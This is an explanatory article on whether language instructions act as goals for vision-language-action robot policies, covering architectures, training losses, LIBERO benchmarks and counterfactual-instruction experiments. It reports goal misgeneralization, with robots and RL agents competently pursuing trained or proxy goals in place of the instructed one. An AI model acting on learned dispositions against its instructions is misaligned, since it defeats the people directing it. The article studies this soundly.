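# Is the instruction the goal? Language commands and learned dispositions in vision-language-action robot policies

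## What is a vision-language-action policy, and how does an instruction reach its actions?

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a neural network that controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate". Developers usually start with a vision-language model, a network that learned from web data to caption pictures and answer questions about them, and train it further on recordings of robots at work. VLA policies have folded laundry, cleared tables and tidied kitchens in unfamiliar homes. The instruction may be the robot's goal, or it may be one of several influences on its actions, alongside the network's own tendencies. To judge which, we need to know how the words affect the motor commands and what training required the network to do with them.

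Formally, a VLA policy is a probability distribution π(a | o, l) over actions a, conditioned on an observation o and an instruction l. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025), from the company Physical Intelligence, defines o as one or more camera images plus the positions of the robot's joints, and a as an "action chunk", a short run of consecutive motor commands that the policy outputs together. In this notation, o and l are inputs of equal rank, and whether l works as a goal depends on what the network has learned to do with it.

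### One control step

Modern VLA systems share a visual encoder, a language backbone and an action decoder, according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026). *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy of the same name in enough detail to follow one step through all three components.

The step begins with two or three camera images, the instruction and the current joint angles. An image encoder turns each image into vectors, one for each patch, and the words of the instruction become vectors of the same length. These vectors, called tokens, go into the backbone, a vision-language model named PaliGemma with 3 billion parameters. PaliGemma is a transformer, so at each layer a token takes in a weighted mixture of information from other tokens, an operation called attention. The token for "bowl" can thus pick up information about the part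 of the image that shows a bowl. A separate set of 300 million weights, the action expert, handles the joint angles and the actions. It starts with 50 action tokens that hold random noise, lets them attend to the image and word tokens, and turns the noise into 50 motor commands in ten rounds. The robot carries out this chunk of commands at up to 50 per second, so a chunk lasts at least a second.

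In the π series, as *Pri4R* (2026) explains, the action tokens can attend to the image and word tokens, but the image and word tokens cannot attend to the action tokens. π0 can therefore compute its representation of the scene and instruction once and reuse it in all ten rounds. The words affect the arm's movement only to the extent that the action tokens draw on that stored representation. Image tokens also far outnumber word tokens. OpenVLA-OFT, a policy described below, encodes each camera view as 256 patch tokens, while a six-word instruction takes only a handful. Attention can still weight a single word heavily, but nothing in the design guarantees that it will.

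A robot typically executes a whole chunk of actions before the policy receives another observation, as Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues (2025) note in *SmolVLA*. The policy then takes in new images and joint angles with the same instruction, and predicts the next chunk.

### What the training loss contains

VLA policies mostly learn by behaviour cloning, which means imitating recorded demonstrations. A human operator typically steers the robot through a task by remote control. The recording stores the camera images, the joint positions and the operator's commands at every moment, and a sentence labels the recording or a segment of it. Training then adjusts the network's weights to maximise the average of log π(a | o, l) over the recorded data, where π(a | o, l) is the probability the policy gives to the demonstrator's action a, given the observation o and the label l.

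Many recent policies do this by flow matching, a relative of the diffusion methods behind image generators. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, state the idea compactly. Take a demonstrated chunk a, draw random noise ε, pick a number τ between 0 and 1, and mix the two into x = (1 − τ)ε + τa. The network v then learns to minimise the average of

‖v(x, τ, o, l) − (a − ε)‖²

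The difference a − ε points from the noise to the demonstrated chunk. At run time, the policy starts from pure noise and follows the predicted direction in small steps, which are π0's ten rounds.

Many different pairs of noise and action can produce the same mixture x, so, as Chen and colleagues point out, the best possible prediction is the average of a − ε given x, τ, o and l. The instruction affects that average only where the demonstrations show different movements for different instructions in otherwise similar situations. If all the demonstrations in a given scene show the same movement, a network that ignores l can reach the same loss as one that uses it.

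This objective measures only how closely the policy's output resembles the recorded action. It has no term for whether the bowl ended up on the plate, whether anything was damaged along the way, or whether the person who gave the instruction would be content with the result. In *LIBERO*, the paper behind the field's most common simulated benchmark, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) define the robot's objective as reaching states that pass a goal test. Reinforcement learning from such a sparse signal is hard, so they train by behaviour cloning instead and use the goal test only to score the finished policy. A cloned policy may still steer around a glass because the demonstrators did, but it has not necessarily learned the reason for the detour. And since every demonstration shows a robot doing some task, the data contain no example of an arm that rightly keeps still.

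The instruction labels in a dataset can be of lower quality than the recorded movements. Shukor and colleagues assembled 481 datasets published by individual practitioners and found unfilled placeholders, commands as vague as "Hold" or "Up", and recordings with no instruction at all. They had a separate vision-language model generate new descriptions. A dataset with clear labels can still lack variety. In a walkthrough for developers of humanoid robots, the chip maker NVIDIA collects 400 demonstrations of one task, labels them all "move the apple to the plate", and trains a policy on them while keeping its language model frozen. Because the label is always the same, this training cannot teach the policy what to do differently for another sentence, so any sensible response to other words has to come from earlier training.

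### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the policies that recur

The backbone first learns from images and text on the web. The policy then goes through robot pretraining on a wide mixture of machines and tasks. Finally, fine-tuning (also called post-training) adapts it to a particular robot or set of tasks.

π0 was pretrained on over 10,000 hours of robot data, including the company's own recordings from seven robot configurations and 68 broadly defined tasks. Some of the labels describe segments only about two seconds long, so the same cluttered table can appear under many different commands. Fine-tuning used from 5 hours of data for the simplest tasks to 100 or more for the hardest. Black and colleagues expect the policy to attempt the fluent strategy shown in the fine-tuning data, and to use what it learned in pretraining to recover when something goes wrong. They also found that π0 followed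 language commands more accurately than a smaller policy without a pretrained vision-language model. As they acknowledge, the two policies also differ in size, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the web data.

OpenVLA-OFT has a much narrower last training stage. Its base, OpenVLA, is a 7-billion-parameter policy pretrained on a million robot episodes. In *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kim, Finn and Liang (2025) adapted it separately to four LIBERO task suites, using 500 demonstrations for each. They had the network output eight steps of actions at once instead of generating them step by step, and trained it to minimize the average absolute difference between its output and the demonstrated commands. Average success rose from 76.5% to 97.1%.

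Kim and colleagues also report that policies on a real two-armed robot could rely on accidental regularities in the images and neglect the instruction. They think this happens partly because the words may matter only at particular moments. In a task such as scooping a named ingredient into a bowl, the instruction determines the correct action once the robot holds the spoon and has to choose a container. To address this, they feed a summary of the instruction into every block of the visual encoder, where it rescales and shifts the image features. They used this method only on the real robot, so the LIBERO version of OpenVLA-OFT lacks it.

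π0.5 extends π0 with more varied data. About 400 hours come from mobile robots in real homes, while 97.6% of the examples in the first training phase come from other sources, such as other robots and the web. It also changes the route of the instruction. The full system first generates a short text m naming the next subtask and then acts on that text:

π(a, m | o, l) = π(a | o, m) · π(m | o, l)

Given "put away the dishes", it might generate "pick up the plate". The user's sentence affects the motors only through m, so the generated subtask may be wrong, or the movement may not match it. Some experiments on the model skip the subtask step. In their LIBERO tests, Chen and colleagues used the observation and the task instruction to compute the representation that π0.5's action tokens read.

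GR00T N1.7 is NVIDIA's 3-billion-parameter policy for humanoid robots. A vision-language model passes its output to a 32-layer transformer, which also receives the robot's state and denoises the actions. *GR00T N1* (2025) describes the same arrangement in the policy's predecessor. NVIDIA (2026) reports pretraining N1.7 on 20,854 hours of first-person video of people at work, compared with a few thousand hours of robot teleoperation for the previous version. SmolVLA is much smaller. Shukor and colleagues designed it to train on a single graphics processor, with about 23,000 robot episodes, and its action expert uses features from only the first half of the language model's layers. Both policies generate actions by flow matching.

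World-action models also learn to predict how the scene will look next. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested two of them, LingBot-VA and FastWAM, alongside π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. LingBot-VA learns to predict future video frames and to act within one system. FastWAM learns from video prediction during training but skips the explicit prediction when it runs. Learning to predict consequences may not tie instructions more firmly to outcomes, because the models are trained to predict recorded futures, which the demonstrator's own actions produced.

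### The LIBERO suites and their altered versions

Most of the experiments on these policies take place in LIBERO, which simulates a single robot arm at household tasks. Liu and colleagues built it to study how robots keep learning new tasks without losing old ones, and supplied 50 human demonstrations for each task. The simulator judges success by logical conditions on the final state, such as a named object being in a named container. Four suites of ten tasks each have become standard:

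| Suite | What the ten tasks have in common | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Put a bowl on a plate, with two identical bowls in view | The layout, and which bowl the instruction means |
| Object | Pick up an object and place it | The object |
| Goal | The same objects in the same places | What the robot should do with them |
| Long | Tasks with many steps | Scenes, objects and actions |

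All ten tasks in LIBERO's Goal suite share one scene, so only the instruction identifies the task. In the other three suites, the scene largely identifies it too. Chen and colleagues express this with conditional entropy, a measure of how much uncertainty about the task T remains after one has seen a given cue. In the LIBERO training data, the entropy given the instruction, H(T | l), is close to zero because each instruction belongs to one task. Outside Goal, the entropy given the scene, H(T | o), is also close to zero because each layout belongs to one task. The two cues therefore carry the same information in those suites, and the training loss cannot distinguish a policy that uses the instruction from one that uses the scene. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the instruction with a random sentence, π0.5 still completed the original task in 78.6% of trials on the Long suite, but in 11.7%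 on Goal.

Even where a policy needs the words, it may use them as little more than a label. Liu and colleagues found that smaller policies performed no better with an encoding of the full task description than with an encoding of a task ID. With so few fixed tasks, a policy does not need to use the structure of a sentence, which limits what LIBERO results can show about policies trained on broader and more varied instructions.

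Standard LIBERO also tests policies on the tasks they trained on. The instruction, objects, background and goal stay the same, while the starting positions shift by amounts that Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, call visually imperceptible. Their extended benchmark makes larger changes, and two of them matter most for the question of goals. The Position perturbation, which Chen and colleagues call "Swap" because objects exchange places, moves the objects but keeps the instruction and goal the same. The Task perturbation changes the target object or the action, for instance by asking the policy to put the plate on the cabinet when it was trained to put the bowl there. Zhou and colleagues kept these altered tasks executable and close to the training tasks.

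Policies that scored above 90% on the standard tests nearly collapsed under both Position and Task changes. On Goal with altered positions, π0.5 succeeded in 38% of trials, and OpenVLA and π0 in none. Rewording the instruction or recolouring an object usually did much less harm. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and attribute it to whether the change requires a different movement. Position and Task changes do, but the familiar movement still succeeds after a paraphrase or a new colour, so a policy could score well just by repeating it. A low score under Position or Task changes doesn't show why the policy failed, because the simulator checks only whether the requested state was reached. An arm that fumbles the right object gets the same zero as one that neatly places the wrong object.

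## What would it mean for the instruction to be the policy's goal?

Suppose someone tells a robot to put a plate on the stove, and the plate ends up there. Calling the instruction the robot's goal could mean three different things, and the outcome doesn't show which of them is true.

### Input, selector or target

On the weakest reading, the instruction is an *input*, meaning that its words enter the network and can change the output. Every VLA policy meets this condition by design, even if the change has nothing to do with what the instruction means.

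A stronger reading makes the instruction a *selector*, which picks one behaviour out of a learned repertoire. Chen and colleagues describe an idealised version, a lookup that compares the current instruction l with the training instructions, finds the index k(l) of the closest one, and produces the movements that went with it:

π_lookup(a | o, l) = π(a | k(l))

The right-hand side no longer depends on the observation o. Real policies are less extreme. Chen and colleagues point out that a policy can keep correcting its movements by sight even when the movement it selected doesn't suit the scene. They call the learned link between an instruction and a familiar family of movements instruction-action binding.

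On the strongest reading, the instruction describes a *target*, a state of affairs that the policy's behaviour reliably brings about. Such a policy has to connect the words with the right objects, places and actions in the current scene, which roboticists call grounding. If the plate is moved, the robot's movement has to change to match. A selector and a policy with a target behave alike as long as the plate stays where it was in training.

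To tell them apart, an experimenter can change a valid instruction in a fixed scene, or move the named object under a fixed instruction, and see whether the behaviour changes to match. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) notes that fine-tuning usually demonstrates only a few of the tasks feasible in a scene, and uses counterfactual instructions that specify one of the others. The task has to be feasible because we learn little about a robot's goal when it fails at something impossible. Jiang and colleagues also swap in arbitrary nouns and unrelated sentences. These can show that the words affect behaviour, but an unrelated sentence has no correct behaviour in the scene, so it can't show that the policy brings about what the words describe.

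Where the arm goes is often more informative than whether it succeeds. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) distinguishes three destinations. As a made-up example, suppose a policy learned to pick up the milk on the left of one scene and the soup at the back of another. We then put the soup on the right of the milk scene and ask for it. If the arm goes left, the policy has inferred the task from the look of the scene, which is a scene shortcut. If it goes to the back, the policy has linked the instruction to the soup's old position, which is an instruction shortcut. If it goes right, the policy has found the soup. Separating the two shortcuts requires changing the instruction, because if we had moved the milk and asked for the milk, both would have sent the arm left.

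Reaching the soup is only part of the target reading, since the instruction also specifies what to do with it. Fang and colleagues therefore report both a grounding rate, which measures how often the robot touches the named object, and a success rate, which measures how often it completes the task.

### Is all of the goal in the words?

The instruction is an external goal channel, an input through which someone outside the policy gives it a goal. The strong thesis about VLA policies is that *all* goal content arrives through this channel. On this view, the weights contribute abilities such as seeing, reaching and grasping, and the instruction determines what the policy uses them to do. If so, every misaligned act is a failure of grounding, and the remedy is to improve how the policy connects words to scenes.

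*Lost in Reconstruction* (2026) says that in many VLAs "language serves primarily as goal conditioning", which is close to the starting point of this thesis. The remark describes the role designers give to the input and leaves open whether anything else in the trained network also steers the arm. The paper also questions the assumption that a policy that reproduces trajectories accurately must have preserved the link between a trajectory and the instruction describing it.

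The rival view is that the weights encode preferences of their own. Some of the clearest evidence that training can produce such preferences comes from agents that receive no instructions. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained small networks by trial and error to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. Some agents then went through a second stage with a different object. Brown and Young then tested each agent in mazes containing two objects, 100 times for each of 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. They gave each object a single score per agent, and these scores predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of held-out pairs. Nothing in the training required such a consistent ranking. Features of the first goal also kept some of their influence on the agents' choices after the second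 stage, even when the second goal didn't share them.

VLA policies are also trained in stages, so goals learned early may persist in them too. But the agents in this experiment learned from rewards in toy mazes, while most VLA policies learn by imitating demonstrations and are given a language instruction. The experiment shows that preferences can form in weights and survive further training, but not whether robot policies have such preferences or what a policy would do if they conflicted with an instruction.

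Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, describe a more demanding kind of internal goal. A policy plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. The PlaNet agent has one learned model of how the world changes and another of how much reward follows, so the reward model is the obvious place to look for such goals. A typical VLA policy is a single network with no separate reward model, and Ngo and colleagues regard it as an open question how far such networks plan implicitly.

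Even if the policy does no planning, a disposition, meaning a stable tendency that the current instruction did not specify, is enough to challenge the strong thesis. Suppose a robot picks up the bowl when someone asks for the plate. Failed grounding explains why it didn't take the plate, but not why it took the bowl instead of stopping or moving its arm aimlessly. Explaining that requires a fact about the weights. A defender of the thesis can reply that this fact matters only because the grounding failed, and that better grounding would make it harmless. The disagreement therefore depends on whether a policy can ground the words properly and still do something nobody asked for.

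On a deflationary view, this dispute is misframed because a policy trained by imitation has no goals, only habits of outputting particular motor commands when given particular images and words. The training loss fits this description well, since it has no term for outcomes.

It is less clear whether habits exclude goals. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) distinguishes describing a system as a device, which maps inputs to outputs, from describing it as an agent, which optimises something. Both descriptions fit a thermostat about equally well. AlphaGo's policy network is purely reactive and can play Go at a high level without searching ahead, yet "it wants to win" is a far shorter description of it than a list of its weights. The same could be true of a cloned robot policy that gets the plate onto the stove from wherever the plate is.

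On this account, the verdict depends on the observer's prior knowledge and on which descriptions are considered. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that goal-directedness measures how well a formal model fits a system and is not an objective property. One of their reasons is that goals can be described at different levels of detail. A mouse that runs to some cheese may be after that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and observing the run doesn't settle which. This seems right as a warning against inferring a rich goal from a single success. The experiments are still useful, because a habit can depend on the object, the word or the scene, and these habits produce different movements when the experimenter varies these separately.

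### Weighing the scene against the words

The strong thesis and its rival both tempt us to put the goal in one place. A formula that Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, and Fang and colleagues both use allows for a mixture:

P(a | o, l) ∝ P(a | o) · P(l | a, o)

The factor P(a | o) is the probability of an action given the scene alone. P(l | a, o) measures how well the instruction fits that action in that scene. The sign ∝ means that we multiply the two for each possible action, then rescale the products to add up to one.

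Suppose the scene favours picking up the bowl over the plate by 95 to 5, the instruction is to pick up the plate, and the words favour the plate by 10 to 1. The bowl gets a weight of 95 × 1 = 95 and the plate 5 × 10 = 50, so the policy picks the plate with probability 50/145, or about 34%. The words raise the plate's probability considerably, from 5%, but the robot still takes the wrong object about two times in three. Reaching 50% would take a ratio of 19 to 1, which cancels the scene's preference, and reaching 90% would take 171 to 1. If the scene favoured neither object, the original ratio of 10 to 1 would be enough for the policy to pick the plate 91% of the time.

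So a policy can be sensitive to language and still not follow the instruction, and the same sensitivity can make it appear to follow instructions in one scene and ignore them in another.

However, the formula is Bayes' rule, so it holds for any policy once we fix how often each instruction occurs. It doesn't imply that the network has separate parts for the scene and the words. A lopsided P(a | o) doesn't amount to a disposition either, because P(a | o) is an average over the instructions that come with a scene. If people ask for the bowl 95 times out of 100, a perfectly obedient robot will also have a P(a | o) of 95 to 5. For that robot, though, the second factor is decisive, because an instruction to take the plate has zero probability given that the robot takes the bowl. A scene preference that persists despite a clear instruction to the contrary would count against the strong thesis.

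Estimating P(a | o) is awkward for a related reason. Fang and colleagues approximate it either by dropping the instruction from an ordinary VLA or by training a separate network without language. They find the separate network cleaner, which makes sense because a policy trained with instructions may treat a missing one as an unusual input.

Xu and colleagues build the two factors into the design of BayesVLA. They first train a vision-only model to propose actions, then train further layers to weigh the proposals against the instruction. BayesVLA completed only 10% of tasks with a changed target in LIBERO-PRO's version of the Object suite, compared with 1% for π0.5.

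### Why the training data leave the question open

In three of the four LIBERO suites, the scene identifies the task, so following the words and following the scene fit the demonstrations equally well. The two rules produce different behavior only in situations outside the data.

Xu and colleagues put a bound on this. The information that the words add about the action, once the policy has seen the scene, is the conditional mutual information I(a; l | o). It can be written in two ways:

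I(a; l | o) = H(a | o) − H(a | o, l) = H(l | o) − H(l | o, a)

The entropies H are never negative here, so the second expression is at most H(l | o), the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the scene. By the first expression, H(l | o) also limits how much the instruction can improve the prediction of the action. If H(l | o) is at most ε, the best vision-only policy has a training loss at most ε above that of the best policy that also reads the instruction.

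To measure H(l | o), Xu and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the instruction from one randomly chosen frame of a demonstration. For LIBERO data with ten instructions, they obtained 1.6 × 10⁻⁹, which is effectively zero. Their own simulated pick-and-place data, with 75 instructions and varied layouts, gave 0.072. They call this substantially higher, but the maximum for 75 equally common instructions is 4.3 nats, so the instruction was still usually easy to predict from the frame. Choosing frames at random probably lowers the estimate, because halfway through a demonstration the gripper is already closing on an object, which reveals the instruction. The words may be indispensable for the first second but redundant for the next ten, so an average over all frames understates their importance.

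That matters for what the bound implies, because a small difference in loss can hide a large difference in behaviour. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, trained a VLA policy on all four LIBERO suites without showing it any instructions:

| LIBERO suite | Success with instructions | Success trained on vision only |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
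| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In Goal, the vision-only policy did about as well as one that picks one of the ten tasks at random.

The problem extends beyond LIBERO, though perhaps in a milder form. On 24 simulated kitchen tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, Lian and colleagues' vision-only policy succeeded in 44.6% of trials and the full policy in 47.8%. On two large collections of real robot recordings, the training loss was 0.13 for the vision-only policy and 0.08 for the full one. The vision-only loss is more than 50% higher, which suggests that the full policy made some use of the instructions there, although Lian and colleagues call the two losses comparable.

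Part of the cause is how people record robot data. *APT* (2026) points out that all the frames of a demonstration share one sentence, so the images and actions vary far more than the language. An action expert that starts from random weights can then learn to predict movements from the images alone. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) examines large datasets assembled from many smaller ones, and traces shortcuts to limited variety within each smaller dataset and marked differences between them. A distinctive table or camera angle may be enough to reveal which tasks to expect.

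Another ambiguity remains even in LIBERO's Goal suite, where the policy needs the instruction to determine which task to do, but each object is in nearly the same place in every demonstration. A policy that finds the bowl and one that goes to where the bowl always is would make the same movements. Data that force a policy to use the instruction to select a task may still not train it to treat the instruction as a goal.

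### Goal misgeneralization and the test for agents

Goal misgeneralization can occur in reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards, when the training data fit more than one goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) define it as a failure in which an agent in a new environment earns little of the intended reward because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent no longer does anything sensible. Their best-known example is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the agent dodged obstacles as skilfully as before, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

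*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a broader definition that covers any learning system, including one without rewards. A model misgeneralizes its goal if, in a new setting, it is capable of the intended goal but its behaviour fits some other goal instead. The model need not represent a goal internally or "desire" to pursue it. In one example, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When paired with a partner that took the wrong order, it kept following, even though it could observe the penalties it received. When Shah and colleagues instead flipped its view upside down, it got stuck, which is a capability failure.

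This definition suits VLA policies, with the complication that their intended goal is something like "do what the instruction says" rather than any particular task. The unintended goal might be "do this scene's usual task". A robot that neatly puts away the bowl when asked for the plate could meet the definition, but we would also need to know that it was capable of handling the plate in that scene. Shah and colleagues provisionally suggest testing for capability by checking whether the model learns the task quickly with a little tuning, compared with learning it from scratch. The same act can also be described as failed grounding without contradiction.

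Langosco and colleagues also tried to make the line between wrong goals and lost capability precise, using the agents and devices of Orseau and colleagues. The method asks which hypothesis better predicts a trajectory τ. The agent hypothesis averages over many possible goals, and assumes that the system pursues one of them more or less well. The device hypothesis averages over many possible reaction rules, such as "turn right at a wall". With equal prior odds, Bayes' rule gives

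P(agent | τ) = p_agent(τ) / (p_agent(τ) + p_device(τ))

A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns low reward while the agent hypothesis predicts its movements better. Langosco and colleagues computed this for four kinds of behaviour in a small grid of squares, with every accessible square as a possible goal. Lower values of −log p mean a better prediction:

| Behaviour | −log p, agent | −log p, device | P(agent) |
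|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in the training layout | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old goal square after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Gets stuck when the starting point moves | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal from any start | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test classifies the policy that returns to the old square as an agent with the wrong goal, and the one that gets stuck as a device. It works in a grid where one can list every goal. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that deciding which goals to include and how probable each one is is generally hard, and that the computation soon becomes intractable in larger environments.

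How we interpret a robot arm's behaviour could depend on which goals we count as possible. A gripper might move smoothly to where the soup used to be and close on air. If "gripper at that spot" counts as a possible goal, this looks like competent pursuit of a wrong goal. It looks more like a memorised movement that no longer works if only arrangements of objects count. As with the mouse and the cheese, more data from the same trials won't resolve this.

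An easier check avoids some of the difficulty. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) scores its agents on both the intended goal and a suspected proxy goal, and also tests them in levels where the two goals agree. An agent that does well on the proxy while failing the intended goal has kept its abilities. Fang and colleagues do much the same for robots by counting how often a policy given a counterfactual instruction completes the scene's original task instead.

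## If only the instruction changes, does the robot do something else?

A robot in a familiar scene often performs the task it learned there, even when someone asks for a different one. How often this happens depends largely on training. If the scene alone was enough to identify the task during training, the instruction may have almost no effect. Policies trained on scenes where only the instruction distinguished the tasks switch between those tasks on command nearly every time.

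### New instructions in familiar scenes

Fang and colleagues built a benchmark called LIBERO-CF around counterfactual instructions. It takes the scene layouts of LIBERO and gives them 50 new, feasible tasks. In the CF-Spatial suite, the instruction names something that was only part of the background during fine-tuning. CF-Object asks for a different object, CF-Long combines new targets with tasks of many steps, and CF-OOD names objects that never appeared in fine-tuning. Fang and colleagues ran each task 50 times and scored the trials against both the new instruction and the scene's original task:

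| Policy | Touches the named object | Touches the trained object | Completes the new task | Completes the original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 83.6% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 63.0% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 65.6% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| X-VLA (0.9 billion parameters) | 37.3% | 56.1% | 13.8% | 39.3% |

A trial can count in both touching columns, because the arm may touch both objects. All four policies touched the trained object more often than the named one. π0.5 completed the original task more than four times as often as the instructed one, so most of its failures came from doing the wrong task, not from a lack of capability.

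The results behind these averages vary considerably. π0 touched the named object in 70.9% of CF-Spatial trials but in only 6.0% of CF-Object trials. On CF-Long, X-VLA completed the new task in 47.6% of trials and the original one in 9.1%, which reverses the usual pattern. A new instruction in an old scene therefore doesn't always trigger the old behaviour, and Fang and colleagues describe such failures as a spectrum.

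They also removed the instruction at test time on the standard LIBERO tasks. Unlike the vision-only policies of Lian and colleagues, these policies had been trained with instructions. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 69.1% of trials, down from 97.1%, and π0.5 in 51.7%, down from 96.9%. In the Goal suite, where ten tasks share one scene, their success rates fell to about 10%.

The size of the drop is not a good measure of how closely a policy follows language, as π0 shows. Without instructions, its success fell from 94.2% to 18.5%, so it looks like the most language-dependent of the three. Yet it completed the original task in 45.0% of LIBERO-CF trials, when the instruction was for a different task. π0 seems to act competently only when given an instruction, even if the instruction doesn't match what it does.

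The trained object appears to attract the arm. When Fang and colleagues removed it from the CF-Spatial scenes and kept the instructions the same, average success across OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5 rose from 20% to 40%, and contact with the named object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%. π0.5 went from 24.4% success to 54.4%, so it was capable of many of the tasks it had been failing. This matters because a failure counts as goal misgeneralization only if the policy is capable of the intended goal. The comparison is imperfect because removing an object also leaves fewer wrong things to touch. OpenVLA-OFT still touched the named object in only 31.9% of trials after the trained object was removed.

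A map of where π0.5 closed its gripper suggests that both the instruction and the scene influenced its grasps. With the trained instruction, the grasps clustered tightly around the trained object. With a counterfactual instruction, they spread over both that object and the named one. With no instruction, most were again at the trained object. This resembles the earlier account of how a policy weighs the scene against the words, in which an instruction can considerably shift the odds of what the robot does and still be outweighed by the scene.

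Fang and colleagues found similar behaviour on a real robot arm. They fine-tuned π0.5 with 20 demonstrations of one main task in each scene and one of each of two alternative tasks. In one scene, the main task was to pick up the middle one of three identical cups. The policy still took the middle cup in 8 of 10 trials when asked for the left one and in 7 of 10 when asked for the right one. It did much better with three drinks of the same shape. After learning mainly to pick up the Coke, it reached for the correct drink in 19 of 20 trials when asked for the Sprite or the Fanta. One plausible reason is that a brand has a fixed appearance, which the backbone may have learned from web data, while "left" depends on where the other cups are.

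The habit took a different form in longer tasks. The policy learned to put an apple on a tray and then a banana, and it frequently added the banana even when the instruction asked for the apple alone. When the instruction reversed the order, the policy often kept the old one. So even when it placed the apple as asked, it may have been replaying the learned sequence without using the word "apple" at all.

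Some parts of an instruction have less influence than others. *LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) again keeps the scenes fixed and adds 59 tasks, each of which changes the object, the destination, the spatial description or the action. π0.5 succeeded in 93.8% of trials on the 40 original LIBERO tasks and 21.4% on the new ones. Its success rate was 29.3% when the object changed, 31.7% when the task became opening a drawer, and 11.0% when the description referred to another object of the same kind. It failed all 260 trials in which the destination changed.

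Twelve of the thirteen tasks with a new destination use scenes from the Spatial suite, whose training tasks all end with a bowl on a plate. In those scenes, training gave the policy no reason to connect the last words of the instruction with anything. The zero is still hard to interpret because Hou and Zhao recorded only success, not whether the robot took the object to the old destination or dropped it on the way.

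On the real arm, a few demonstrations of other tasks were enough to make π0.5 follow changed instructions more often. After 20 demonstrations of stacking cups and none of the alternatives, it succeeded in 3 of 10 trials when told to put the cup on a plate and in none when told to put it in a basket. Fang and colleagues report that with two demonstrations of each alternative, it succeeded in 8 of 10 trials for both.

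### Scenes where only the words identify the task

A policy that ignores an instruction in one scene may follow it closely in another. Xie and Alanwar (2026) showed this in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, using three LIBERO suites. They kept the starting state fixed and swapped in the instruction for another task that was valid in the scene. They then checked the result against every task's success conditions to see which task the robot had done, as well as whether it was the right one. They ran 21,350 episodes with OpenVLA-OFT and 5,400 with π0.5.

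When the instruction was swapped, OpenVLA-OFT completed the newly instructed task in 97% of episodes in the Goal suite. In the Object suite, where each target comes with its own arrangement of other objects, it did so in at most 1% of episodes. In 97 to 100% of Object episodes, it completed the scene's usual task, even though the instruction named another visible object.

These figures come from policies trained on one suite each, but a single OpenVLA-OFT policy trained on all four suites gave almost the same result, with 98% on Goal and 0% on Object. The same weights therefore respond to instructions in one scene but not in another. The policy has a disposition tied to particular scenes, since a general inability to process the sentences would affect every scene.

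π0.5 also reached 97% on Goal, but it behaved differently on Object. It completed the instructed task in 28% of the swapped episodes, the scene's usual task in 30%, and neither in 42%. With an unreadable instruction, by contrast, it succeeded at the usual task in 62 to 72%. A clear but conflicting instruction thus disrupted the old behaviour more often than it replaced it with the requested one. Xie and Alanwar conclude that how far a policy drops a redundant instruction depends on its training recipe.

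They also degraded the sentences in steps, down to gibberish and an empty string. On Goal, OpenVLA-OFT handled paraphrases as well as the original wording, and still completed 74% of the swapped tasks when only the content words remained. With gibberish or no words at all, it completed only 10 to 13%. It then carried out a single default task, either turning on the stove or putting the bowl on it, and succeeded only when the swapped instruction happened to ask for that task. π0.5 also fell back on one default task.

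A default task shows that the weights can bias the robot towards one task even when the scene fits ten equally well. On Goal, though, any readable instruction overrides that bias. The scene habit on Object is a greater challenge to the idea that the goal comes entirely from the instruction, because the habit persists even when the instruction is clear.

Xie and Alanwar got the 97% result by swapping in only instructions that the policy had trained on in the same Goal scene. When Hou and Zhao gave π0.5 new instructions in Goal scenes, its success fell from 97.0% to 30.0%. We would expect reliable switching among ten known tasks even if the instruction only acts as a selector, so the 97% result doesn't show that the policy can treat a new description as a target.

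Xie and Alanwar found that a policy can follow instructions even when the words were redundant during fine-tuning. This conflicts with the simple account that fits the results so far, that a policy learns to use the words to the extent that they add information beyond the scene. To test that account directly, they fine-tuned OpenVLA on the Goal demonstrations with a coloured square painted in the corner of every image, using a different colour for each task, so that the image alone identified the task. The policy still followed 92% of the swapped instructions, compared with 93% for a policy trained without squares. When the instruction was unreadable, the square hardly helped it choose a task. Xie and Alanwar think that the language pathway, already trained in the base model, fitted the data before the policy had any need to learn about the square.

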